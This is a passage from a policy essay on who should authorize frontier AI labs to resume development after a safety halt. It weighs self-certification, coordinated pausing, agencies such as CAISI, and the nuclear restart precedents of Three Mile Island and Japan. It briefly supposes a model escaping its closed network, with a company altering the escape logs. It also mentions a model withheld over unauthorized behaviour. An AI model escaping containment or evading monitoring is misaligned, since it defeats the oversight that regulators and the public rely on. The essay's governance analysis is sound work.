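Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators and that governments and industry govern the pace of AI together. In his reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf says he believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that the plan amounts to letting the industry regulate itself, with promises that Anthropic can revise whenever they get in its way. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the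 public.

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would help much. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept them because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is a problem too. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one, and an evaluator on equal pay would probably depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

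Some of this is prediction, and the METR and Redwood review is partly evidence against it, because the two groups published unflattering findings about a leading company without any government power behind them. But Karpf seems to be right about authority. The review could not have made OpenAI wait, and Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it at its own discretion.

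Defenders of self-certification can reply that no other body is yet able to do the job. Even the US government's testers had OpenAI's experts on hand when they examined GPT-5.6. If an agency had to approve every restart tomorrow, it might sign whatever the developer sent, which would still amount to self-certification. Lifland concedes that officials would face contested judgement calls, given how immature the science of risk assessment is, but still wants the government to be able to block training because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

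By November Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asking for much the same power, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. So he doesn't defend self-certification as a permanent arrangement either. The lack of a capable regulator is a reason to let developers decide while governments build one, but not to delay building it.

### Pausing together

If each developer decides alone, the most optimistic one restarts first and the others feel pressure to follow. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a remedy. A developer whose model fails a test for a dangerous capability, such as helping to design biological weapons, would stop training that model and similar ones, stop offering them to users, and hold back related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same with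 their similar models. Everyone would then wait while the first developer investigates and adds safeguards. Alaga and Schuett did not try to set the danger thresholds or to define when two models are similar.

Who can allow development to resume depends on which of the four versions the developers adopt. If pausing is voluntary, each developer presumably decides for itself, restrained only by public pressure. This is self-certification again, but companies that stopped because of another developer's model face a new difficulty, since that developer holds most of the evidence about the danger.

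If developers sign an agreement to pause, it can set the terms for resuming. It might require the consent of the other signatories, or let each company resume once it meets a threshold they all accepted beforehand. A company that restarted early could then face a claim for breach of contract. But rivals that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett single out as a major obstacle. They also cite a survey that found little support for having developers scrutinise one another.

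A single auditor avoids some of that problem. It would test several developers' models and tell all the developers when a model failed, so it would be the obvious body to confirm that the danger had passed. But its authority would come from its contracts, and a developer that disliked its verdict might not renew. When the law requires developers to pause, the legislature can take the decision away from the industry by naming a public body to permit the restart.

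The 2026 pauses were not coordinated in any of these ways. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint voluntary pause with staff in September. Siddiqui expected agreement with rivals to be difficult. Lotz notes that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Common standards would help, but someone would still have to judge whether each company met them.

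### Telling a real finding from a formality

An outsider can start by checking when the company wrote down its conditions for resuming. The company should have written them before it wanted to restart, and made them specific enough that any failure to meet them would be visible. For example, it could promise not to resume until testers who know the system have made a set number of attempts to escape from it and failed every time.

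Whether the company's reviewers ever refuse anything also matters. On 28 September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont reports. This is fairly good evidence that people inside OpenAI can stop something, although the decision was about releasing a model rather than restarting development, and the company announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet the president.

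A pause may also be less of a sacrifice than it looks. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Comparing the training schedule from before the decision with a record of what the company's chips did afterwards would be a surer check. The same records would be useful at OpenAI, which Siddiqui notes was so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Chips taken off a training run can sometimes serve customers instead, so a company might give up less than usual by pausing at such a time. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

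Announcements alone can't settle these questions. tbreak reported that Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August statement "the case for safety by press release". Longer documents have the same weakness. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A readiness finding deserves more trust if outside evaluators chose what to examine, finished checking the repairs before work resumed, and were free to publish any disagreement.

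## Giving the decision to a national regulator

In many dangerous industries, a company that has had to stop work needs a public agency's permission to start again. Aviation and nuclear power work this way, but no country has such an agency for frontier AI. The United States and Britain have government bodies that test models but can't issue orders. The European Union has an office that can, but its powers mostly concern models on the market.

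### What a regulator would need

Corvid, the imaginary company whose model got out of its closed network, has repaired the fault and asks its national regulator for permission to restart. The regulator needs a law that gives it authority to decide. Without one, Corvid either needs nobody's permission or has to bargain with whichever minister issued the order, as Anthropic did in June. A statute can say which activities need approval and who gives it, but it goes out of date quickly. If it covers only runs above a certain amount of compute, it may miss a smaller run that is just as dangerous. Legislators can let the agency update the definitions, but this also lets officials widen their own powers.

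The law also needs a standard. If it requires only that the risk be "acceptable", officials can respond to failures that nobody foresaw, but Corvid won't know what to fix or what else they might demand. A numerical limit is clearer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, gives the example of limiting each company to a 1% risk per month of human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. The group admits that this is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach roughly 40% in a year and a half. Nobody can yet measure such risks reliably, but a published limit would at least let the public see how much risk the government had accepted on its behalf.

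The regulator needs people who can read Corvid's evidence and notice what is missing from it. Permanent staff build up experience and don't depend on the industry for their next contract, but governments struggle to match the industry's pay. Outside auditors are quicker to bring in, but the regulator still needs enough expertise of its own to tell a good audit from a bad one.

The staff also need a legal right to information. Anna August (2026), a professional AI auditor, describes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records it didn't need. Engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, and August learned of it only because the university had hired her to do an audit. She wants compulsory incident reports and audits that cover testing environments as well as released products. However, a company may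 speak less freely to an agency that can punish it, and any copies of its secrets kept in government offices could be stolen. Inspectors can reduce the risk of theft by working on the company's premises.

A regulator who can be fired for an unwelcome decision may avoid making it. Legislatures have traditionally dealt with this by setting fixed terms and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. But a regulator with this protection could keep a halt in place for years against the wishes of an elected government.

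### How the existing bodies measure up

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). No developer or official has to act on its findings. Kessler credited CAISI with the analysis behind the June order, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its tests had little influence and that the outcome came from a struggle among people the president listens to.

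CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, and a temporary loan brought that to about $15 million in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $26 million to do a minimal version of the work the administration has assigned to it, and $84 million to do all of it. That work covers testing, standards and monitoring, so ruling on restarts would presumably add to the cost. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. As written, the bill would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, because another committee set a ceiling. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

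CAISI's independence is weaker still. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months. By November the center had no permanent head, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In June the administration also stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, which prompted a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). NIST, its parent agency, still posts the center's draft guidance and material on Chinese models, so the restriction seems to fall mainly on American models, whose developers would be the ones asking to restart.

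Britain's AI Security Institute is much stronger technically than CAISI. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Transformer reports that it has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, while the Associated Press reports eight times the funding. The two outlets use different figures for CAISI's funding, but both put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million a year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. The difference between the two bodies seems to affect their results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI, although CAISI may have reported some privately.

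Most of the AI Security Institute's technical job offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its September recruitment notice, *Misuse Red Team*. Nearly half of the top figure is a special allowance added to the civil service base salary. For CAISI's technical staff, the Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and expects senior researchers to need more. Both £145,000 and $195,200 are about half of what Karpf saw Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs. Keeping staff is also difficult. The institute's *Careers* page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist.

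The institute has no regulatory powers. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks talking to developers and to Washington to keep the institute's access to models before release. The institute got that access, and its scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October. But a regulator can't responsibly end a halt if the company that wants to restart can decide what the regulator sees.

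The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through outside experts. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The office had around 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the AI Act. It also has no separate protection from its political superiors, the commissioners, who want safe AI but also want Europe to catch up in building it.

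For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 staff in 2025 and a budget of a little under $1 billion, more than sixty times CAISI's. It oversees more than 90 power reactors and thousands of other users of nuclear material, whereas an AI regulator might deal with fewer than ten developers and so would need far fewer staff. A budget of that size is more plausible than it may seem. The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as the UK does.

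### One head or several

A single agency head can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame. A commission takes longer and may split, but a company or politician who wants a particular answer has to persuade several people, and members who lose the vote can publish their reasons. For a decision as hard to reverse as restarting a dangerous training run, the case for a commission looks stronger. In the United States, though, much of that case depended on a legal protection that has largely disappeared.

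On 29 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed presidents to remove its members only for cause. The Court held 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that presidents can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. Those commissions would include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

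The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove any agency head who exercises it. The Court said an agency exercises such power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A commission that decided whether Corvid could restart would almost certainly be doing this. In a ruling the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI agency would have no such tradition. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes even that ruling as narrow, because it was based on the administration's failure to let the dismissed governor argue her case.

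Congress can still regulate how an agency acts. It could require a commission to publish its testers' findings before lifting a halt, so that a president who wanted a different answer would have to overrule them in public. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. Suppose a commission has five seats, the president's party holds three, and ending a halt takes four votes. Dismissing the two opposition members would not help a president who wanted to lift the halt, because three votes would still be too few. The president would need the Senate to confirm a more cooperative replacement.

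The same rule gives no protection against a president who wants the halt to continue, since dismissing two members would leave the commission unable to lift it. If the halt instead lapsed unless four members voted to extend it, the same dismissals would let development resume. A voting rule can therefore protect the regulator from political pressure in only one direction, so legislators have to choose whether they are more worried about a president ending the halt too early or keeping it too long.

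*Slaughter* did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials, such as a chief scientist whom the agency's head appoints. It does not apply outside the United States, so Britain could still give its regulator's members secure terms.

### Who would loosen the AI Futures Project's limits?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing American AI development, which it calls tentative. It mostly assumes that the federal government would enforce the limits. It discusses how to impose them more than who would relax them, but each option implies who that would be.

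The simplest scheme is a temporary pause. The government might require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until one of the other schemes is ready. The government would therefore end the pause once a replacement was ready, even if nobody had found that training had become safer.

A second scheme would let some development continue. Companies would use at least, say, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages, and the government would adjust them after measuring how fast capabilities were growing. An official could loosen this limit by changing a number, which might attract less public attention than lifting a halt.

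Instead of using those percentages, the government could forbid companies to use any model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. This is a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. The restriction on each model would end automatically, so the government would need to act only to change the waiting time. Auditors would have some influence, because they would decide what counts as AI research.

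The group prefers the risk limit, if governments can carry it out well. Several outside assessors with access like an employee's would each estimate a company's risk over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company was under the limit. The assessors would in effect decide whether a particular company could go ahead, while the government would set the limit and give the assessors their role. The government could also relax the limit for everyone, for instance if China sped up.

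The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this option is the most vulnerable to a hostile government. A rule about computing power applies to every company equally, but a risk estimate is a matter of judgement. Officials could use it to punish a company they dislike, and the company would struggle to prove bias. The June order and the White House's reported antipathy toward Anthropic make this a serious worry, and a good reason to start with the cruder rules in the United States, even though they track the danger less well.

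### Delay, caution and growth

With American frontier companies so closely matched, a regulator that took three months over each request could decide who leads the industry. But the regulator can do much of its work during the halt. Testers inside Corvid can watch the repairs instead of reading about them afterwards, and the agency can clear the safest workloads first. The June order lasted only 18 days, which shows that Washington can move quickly when the president's advisers take an interest, but not that it can examine evidence carefully at that speed.

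Officials may also delay because the public is more likely to blame them for a mistaken restart than for a mistaken refusal. If Corvid restarts and its model causes a disaster, everyone will know who signed the permission. If the agency wrongly refuses, a medicine or a scientific result may arrive late, but few people will trace the delay back to the refusal. A deadline and a duty to give reasons would make this caution more visible. Some caution is still justified, because a mistaken refusal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken restart.

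American institutions currently lean toward favoring AI development. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists spreading AI through the US economy first among CAISI's priorities. CAISI's mission also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST. An agency with those goals would find it awkward to keep America's leading developers idle. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from Commerce to the Energy, State or War department. Each has relevant expertise, but a military department might want the most capable models for itself. A separate agency whose only task was safety would avoid that conflict, though it would have fewer allies when a president or an industry wanted the halt lifted quickly.

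The shortage of experts will take longest to fix. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing may happen until a frightening incident creates sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. Congress could then find the money in a week, but new testers would need months to learn the systems they were judging. If the same incident also caused a halt, the companies would have to wait while the testers learned.

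## How nuclear regulators decided on restarts after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear regulators have made many decisions about whether a halted reactor may restart, but no AI regulator has yet made such a decision about a halted developer. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut for six years before letting it run. After the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, all of Japan's reactors stopped, and a new agency has since ruled on restarts one reactor at a time.

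### An order that listed what would end it

Three Mile Island had two reactors. Unit 1 had stopped for refuelling in February 1979 and was still off on 28 March, when Unit 2 lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Nothing had gone wrong at Unit 1, but it had the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the same operator, Metropolitan Edison. On 2 July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Unit 1 to stay shut until after a public hearing. In a second order, on 9 August, the Commission gave its reasons and explained how the halt could end.

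Bickwit, the agency's general counsel, circulated a near-final text of that order two days earlier (*TMI-1 Order*, 1979). Staff had found that Babcock & Wilcox reactors were unusually sensitive to faults in the system that feeds water to the steam generators, which left operators with a lot to do when something went wrong. Staff also wanted proof that Metropolitan Edison could run one reactor while cleaning up the damaged one next door.

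The text listed tasks to address these worries. Before any restart, the company had to make its emergency water supply more reliable, retrain and re-examine every control room operator, separate the two units' pipes and ventilation, and show that it had enough capable managers and enough money. Less urgent work, such as extending emergency plans to ten miles around the plant, could continue after the restart if the company was making reasonable progress.

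A licensing board of one lawyer and two scientists would hear evidence and decide whether the listed tasks were sufficient. The agency's director of reactor regulation would then certify that the company had completed them. Bickwit's text gave the five commissioners 25 days from that certification to decide whether to lift the halt, but it set no deadline for the earlier stages. In May 1985 the commissioners voted 20 days after the director certified that the company had met all 155 conditions, but reaching that point had taken nearly six years. Anthropic had no comparable process in June 2026, when it received a letter that gave no reasons, conditions or end date.

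American law also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to lift the order once the company had resolved the concerns behind it, a feature worth copying. This duty arose because the Commission, which thought the danger was urgent, had not given the company the usual chance to contest the order before it took effect. The Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), which allowed the reactor to restart, relies heavily on this duty. The halt would continue by default, but only while the original reasons for it remained. The duty also allowed the commissioners to permit a restart before some of the appeals within the agency were finished.

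### Cheating on the operators' examination

The Commission expected about 60 days of hearings, but the board held 155. The record passed 100,000 pages, according to *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (Stapleton, 1985), a federal appeals court's ruling on the restart. Thirteen parties took part and could cross-examine the company's witnesses. They included the state of Pennsylvania, a local citizens' group and a married couple, Norman and Marjorie Aamodt. In August 1981 the board found the company's management good enough to run Unit 1. In December it found the equipment and emergency plans adequate too, provided the company corrected various deficiencies.

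By then the board had reopened the question of management. Just before its August decision, it had learned that two shift supervisors had cheated in April on the agency's licensing examination. Operators' mistakes had made the accident at Unit 2 much worse, so operator competence was one of the main things the restart depended on, and the cheating cast doubt on it. The board appointed Gary Milhollin, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, as special master, an official who takes evidence and advises the judges. Each operator testified without the others in the room.

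The board's ruling, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Partial Initial Decision* (1982), identifies four definite cheaters: the two supervisors, and two operators who had cheated on the company's own tests. The plant's operating engineer also admitted giving an answer to a candidate. Milhollin judged the overall integrity of the operating staff inadequate and found that the manager of operations, Michael Ross, had deliberately kept the invigilator away from the examination. The board cleared Ross and pointed out that some 30 to 40 licensed staff had not cheated, though they easily could have. Every candidate had since taken a stricter examination, so the board saw no remaining danger and again favored a restart, with extra checks on training.

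An appeal board was less satisfied, and ruled in May 1984 that the cheating might reflect wider failures in the training program. It told the licensing board to take more evidence. The licensing board did so and approved the program again a year later. Three sets of qualified people had examined much the same evidence and reached three different conclusions. The extra layers of review made the inquiry more thorough but also created more opportunities for disagreement.

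### Was the company fit to run a reactor?

A worse scandal concerned leak measurements at Unit 2. Operators must regularly measure how much cooling water is leaking and shut the reactor down if the leakage exceeds a limit. Harold Hartman, a former operator, alleged that staff had falsified these measurements before the accident. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal count and no contest to six more. Repairs to Unit 1 could not resolve this problem, because inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a plant and rely on the company to report the rest truthfully.

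The Commission asked whether there was reasonable assurance that the company had enough character to run the plant safely and obey the rules. It considered, among other things, the company's honesty, willingness to follow requirements and acceptance of responsibility. It looked for a pattern over time and gave credit for efforts to correct mistakes.

Four of the five commissioners concluded that the company now passed this test, mostly because different people ran it. GPU Nuclear, a new company in the same group, had replaced Metropolitan Edison as operator. Eight of its twelve senior officers had joined the group after the accident. It had 55 people working on training, compared with seven at Metropolitan Edison, and three outside directors sat on a safety committee with its own staff. Prosecutors had found no evidence that GPU Nuclear's directors or officers knew about the falsified tests.

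The fifth commissioner, James Asselstine, disagreed. He argued that his colleagues had looked at each scandal separately, found that the people responsible had moved to other jobs, and never asked why the same company kept having scandals. He also complained that the company tended to reform only when a scandal threatened to delay the restart. This last objection is hard to answer because a company has every reason to behave well during a halt, which makes its good behavior weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. Asselstine wanted inspectors at the plant around the clock for at least a year, an on-site representative for Pennsylvania, and a limit of a quarter of full power for six months.

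Commissioner Frederick Bernthal, who voted for the restart, noticed that no commissioner had seriously tried to shut down the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, although Three Mile Island's management also ran it. He thought this was inconsistent with the doubts about the company's integrity, and he suspected that those doubts had little basis in fact. But someone who took the doubts seriously could equally conclude that the Commission should have looked harder at Oyster Creek.

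Three Mile Island Unit 1 ran until 2019 without a serious accident. That supports the majority's decision to allow the restart, although one reactor's record can't show that the risk was small.

### The referendum and the vote

The Christian Science Monitor's *Neighbors vote to keep Pennsylvania A-plant shut* (1982) reported that residents of three nearby counties voted two to one against restarting Unit 1 in a nonbinding referendum in May 1982. The Commission's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, had said that the result would influence the agency. When the Commission addressed the vote three years later, it called such votes a valuable sign of public concern but explained that Congress had empowered it to license reactors only on its own expert judgment of their safety. The vote therefore gave the Commission reason only to explain its decision more fully.

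The Commission did not have to consider the residents' fear either. Its 1979 order had left open whether the hearing could address psychological distress, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that environmental law did not require the Commission to do so. The Commission had strong technical competence and a clear mandate from Congress, but many of the people living closest to the reactor did not accept its decision as legitimate.

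On 29 May 1985, commissioners Palladino, Bernthal, Thomas Roberts and Lando Zech voted to lift the halt, and Asselstine voted against. Pennsylvania's governor and both of its US senators had asked for a delay, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Bernthal was confident that the reactor was safe, but thought his colleagues had squandered public trust by refusing further hearings on the remaining allegations. Roberts noted that none of the commissioners who had ordered the hearing in 1979 was still in office.

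The decision allowed GPU Nuclear to restart the reactor gradually. The company had to propose a schedule for raising power in steps, with pauses to check the plant, and the agency's staff had to approve it before startup. The staff had approved the schedule by 5 June, according to *Augmented Inspection Program for TMI-1 Restart* (Dircks, 1985). The company expected to need at least 99 days to reach sustained full power, and the Commission ordered broad inspections after six and twelve months of operation. The Commission rejected an earlier staff proposal to limit power to 25%, because it no longer doubted the company's integrity. Lawsuits kept the reactor shut down through the summer, and it restarted in October.

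### Why it took six years

Equipment damage unrelated to the hearings caused part of the delay. In 1981 a corrosive chemical contaminated the cooling water and damaged the steam generators. Asselstine noted in May 1985 that the company had only recently finished the repairs, so a faster regulator would have shortened the six-year delay by less than it might seem.

The main procedural problem was that the inquiry into management had no clear limit. The board dealt with the equipment and emergency plans by December 1981, 28 months after the August order. The final vote came 41 months later, and the agency spent most of that time on the company's competence and honesty. New evidence kept reopening the question of whether the company could be trusted. Besides the cheating and the falsified tests, GPU's lawsuit against Babcock & Wilcox brought thousands of pages of company records to light, and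 an engineer who had criticised safety procedures during the Unit 2 cleanup complained of harassment.

In February 1985 the Commission decided that none of the new allegations justified more hearings before the restart, and it moved the question of who had falsified the leak tests into a separate proceeding. It could have limited the hearings in a similar way years earlier if the 1979 order had specified how to deal with late evidence. Bernthal blamed the form of the proceeding, which he called "neither fish nor fowl" because it was partly a trial and partly the enforcement of an order.

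GPU Nuclear estimated that each month of delay cost its customers $6.7 million. The Commission said that economics played no part in deciding whether the reactor was safe to run, but in the same order it cited the company's estimate as one reason not to postpone the restart while opponents went to court.

### Japan's new regulator

Japan had 54 reactors when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The reactors at other plants all stopped within 14 months, mostly because they shut down for routine inspections and didn't restart. To prevent power shortages, ministers allowed two reactors at the Ohi plant to run for about a year from July 2012. Since then, every restart has required the approval of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission that parliament created in 2012.

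The previous regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the industry had captured the regulator. Parliament attached the new Authority to the environment ministry and made its commissioners independent in their decisions.

The Authority's standards took effect in July 2013 and apply to old reactors as well as new ones. They require protection against larger earthquakes and tsunamis, equipment to limit a severe accident, and defenses against terrorists, and they forbid placing important safety buildings over an active fault. A company restarting a reactor needs three approvals from the Authority: one for changes to the basic design, one for detailed construction plans, and one for its operating rules. The Authority then inspects the reactor as it returns to service. The process has no fixed deadline. Tomari 3, on the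 northern island of Hokkaido, entered review in July 2013 and passed only the first of these steps in July 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's latest count of Japanese reactors lists 15 in operation, three with initial approval, six under review and eight for which nobody has applied. In September 2026 the owner of Hamaoka 3 and 4 announced that it would withdraw its applications after an inquiry into manipulated earthquake data (World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026)). That moves two reactors from the group under review to the group without applications. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, counts 33 remaining reactors, one more than the American total, which apparently omits a reactor that the Authority has refused to approve. The other 21 of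 the original 54 have closed permanently.

| Position after the Hamaoka withdrawal | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Restarted | 15 |
| Initial approval, but not restarted | 3 |
| Under review | 4 |
| No current application | 10 |
| Refused | 1 |
| Scrapped since the accident | 21 |
| Total in March 2011 | 54 |

Washinmura's *Japan Proposes Rebuilding Multiple Nuclear Reactors, First Specific Targets Since Fukushima* (2026) gives a higher figure of 24 reactors under decommissioning, but this includes three that closed before 2011.

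The Authority refused only one of 25 applications, but companies gave up on many reactors before it had to decide. Ten of the scrapped reactors were at the two Fukushima plants, and the owners of most of the others judged that the upgrades would not be profitable. A regulator's refusal rate is therefore an incomplete measure of how strict it is, because it leaves out requests that companies withdrew or never made.

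### Sendai, Tsuruga and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Sendai 1, in the far south, was the first reactor to restart under the new standards. Its owner, Kyushu Electric, applied in July 2013, as soon as the standards took effect. The Authority approved the basic design in September 2014. The governor of Kagoshima prefecture consented that November, before the Authority completed its other approvals the following spring. The reactor started on 11 August 2015, 25 months after the application.

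Tsuruga 2 was the first reactor to be refused a restart. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power, applied in November 2015, according to the World Nuclear Association's table. In July 2024 the Authority found that the company could not rule out an active fault under the reactor building, and it formally refused the application that November. The table describes the reactor as breaking the standards because of an active fault, which is stronger than what the Authority found. The company had to show that the ground was safe, so continuing uncertainty counted against it. The decision did not force the company to scrap the reactor, and the company may apply again with better evidence.

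Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, on the Sea of Japan coast, was harder to restart because it belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* reports that it received the Authority's permission in December 2017. A blog post, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Resumes Commercial Operation* (2026), says the Authority barred it from operating in 2021 because it was poorly protected against terrorist attack. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and equipment for detecting intruders had stayed broken for long periods. The Authority lifted the ban in December 2023, after also reviewing whether TEPCO was fit to run a nuclear plant.

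TEPCO then waited for Niigata prefecture's consent. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi agreed in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly followed in December. The reactor started on 21 January 2026, eight years after the Authority first approved it, and entered commercial operation in April. TEPCO plans to restart unit 7 by 2030 but has not decided what to do with the plant's other five reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026).

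### Consent that no statute requires

Japan's nuclear safety law gives governors no power to block a restart. Their influence comes from safety agreements that companies have signed with prefectures and host towns, and from the custom of waiting for local consent. The host town, the prefectural assembly and the governor usually each approve the restart. Other neighbors have to negotiate for a say. At Tokai 2, north-east of Tokyo, the owner has agreed to seek the understanding of six municipalities, including some that don't host the plant.

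In Pennsylvania, three counties voted clearly against a restart, but the law did not let the Commission consider their votes. In Niigata, a survey found residents split, according to Nuclear Engineering International, yet TEPCO waited nearly two years after the security ban ended for approval from a governor who had no statutory veto. A company that must work beside the same towns for decades has good reason not to defy them.

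Local consent can be given under outside pressure. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the central government asked Governor Hanazumi to approve the restart, both to secure the electricity supply and to help the struggling TEPCO. World Nuclear News puts the gain to TEPCO from units 6 and 7 at about 100 billion yen ($633 million) a year. The Authority had already made its technical decision, so pressure to restart fell on the governor. Because consent rests on custom, no statute sets a deadline for it or specifies what evidence a governor must consider, and a company in enough of a hurry might decide to proceed without it.

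### What a designer can borrow

The Japanese reform suggests keeping the decision away from any ministry that wants the industry to grow. Congress did this for US nuclear power a few years before Three Mile Island, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission and gave safety to a separate agency. America's AI testers, however, work inside the Commerce Department. Separation doesn't remove all political pressure. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Japan's government adopted a policy in 2022 of restarting as many reactors as possible, and that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi is pushing for more. But the government can't order the Authority to approve a restart, so it has to press its case in other ways, such as asking a governor.

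Experience in both countries also shows why a regulator may need to judge the company as well as the repair. Suppose Corvid has built a much stronger closed network, but its engineers altered the logs of its model's escape. Testing the network would not be enough, because the regulator would depend on Corvid's logs to learn of the next escape. A law could let the regulator consider Corvid's honesty. To avoid repeating the Three Mile Island restart process, the law should define which conduct is relevant, how recent it must be, and when new allegations go to a separate inquiry. Given Asselstine's warning about good behavior during a halt, the regulator should keep monitoring Corvid closely after the restart.

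Local consent is harder to adapt to AI. A reactor accident mainly harms the surrounding region, so it makes sense to ask the people who live there. The town that hosts Corvid's data center has no special claim to speak for everyone a dangerous model could harm, though it may still have an informal veto if it controls the building permits or the power supply. If legislators want a wider public to have a say, they should name who gives consent and set a deadline, so that the developer doesn't end up negotiating with whoever can obstruct it.

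Approving restarts one unit at a time has worked fairly well. Japan could restart Sendai 1 while experts were still studying the ground under Tsuruga 2, and companies learned from the early reviews what the Authority wanted. An AI regulator could approve training runs individually, much as OpenAI restored its workloads one by one. This works best when a fault is confined to one run. If two of Corvid's runs share monitoring software or careless managers, a fault in one is a reason to stop both. In Japan, security failings at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa led the Authority to bar the whole plant from restarting. The American commissioners never properly explained why their doubts about a company's character applied at its Three Mile Island plant but not at its Oyster Creek plant.

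### Where the comparison fails

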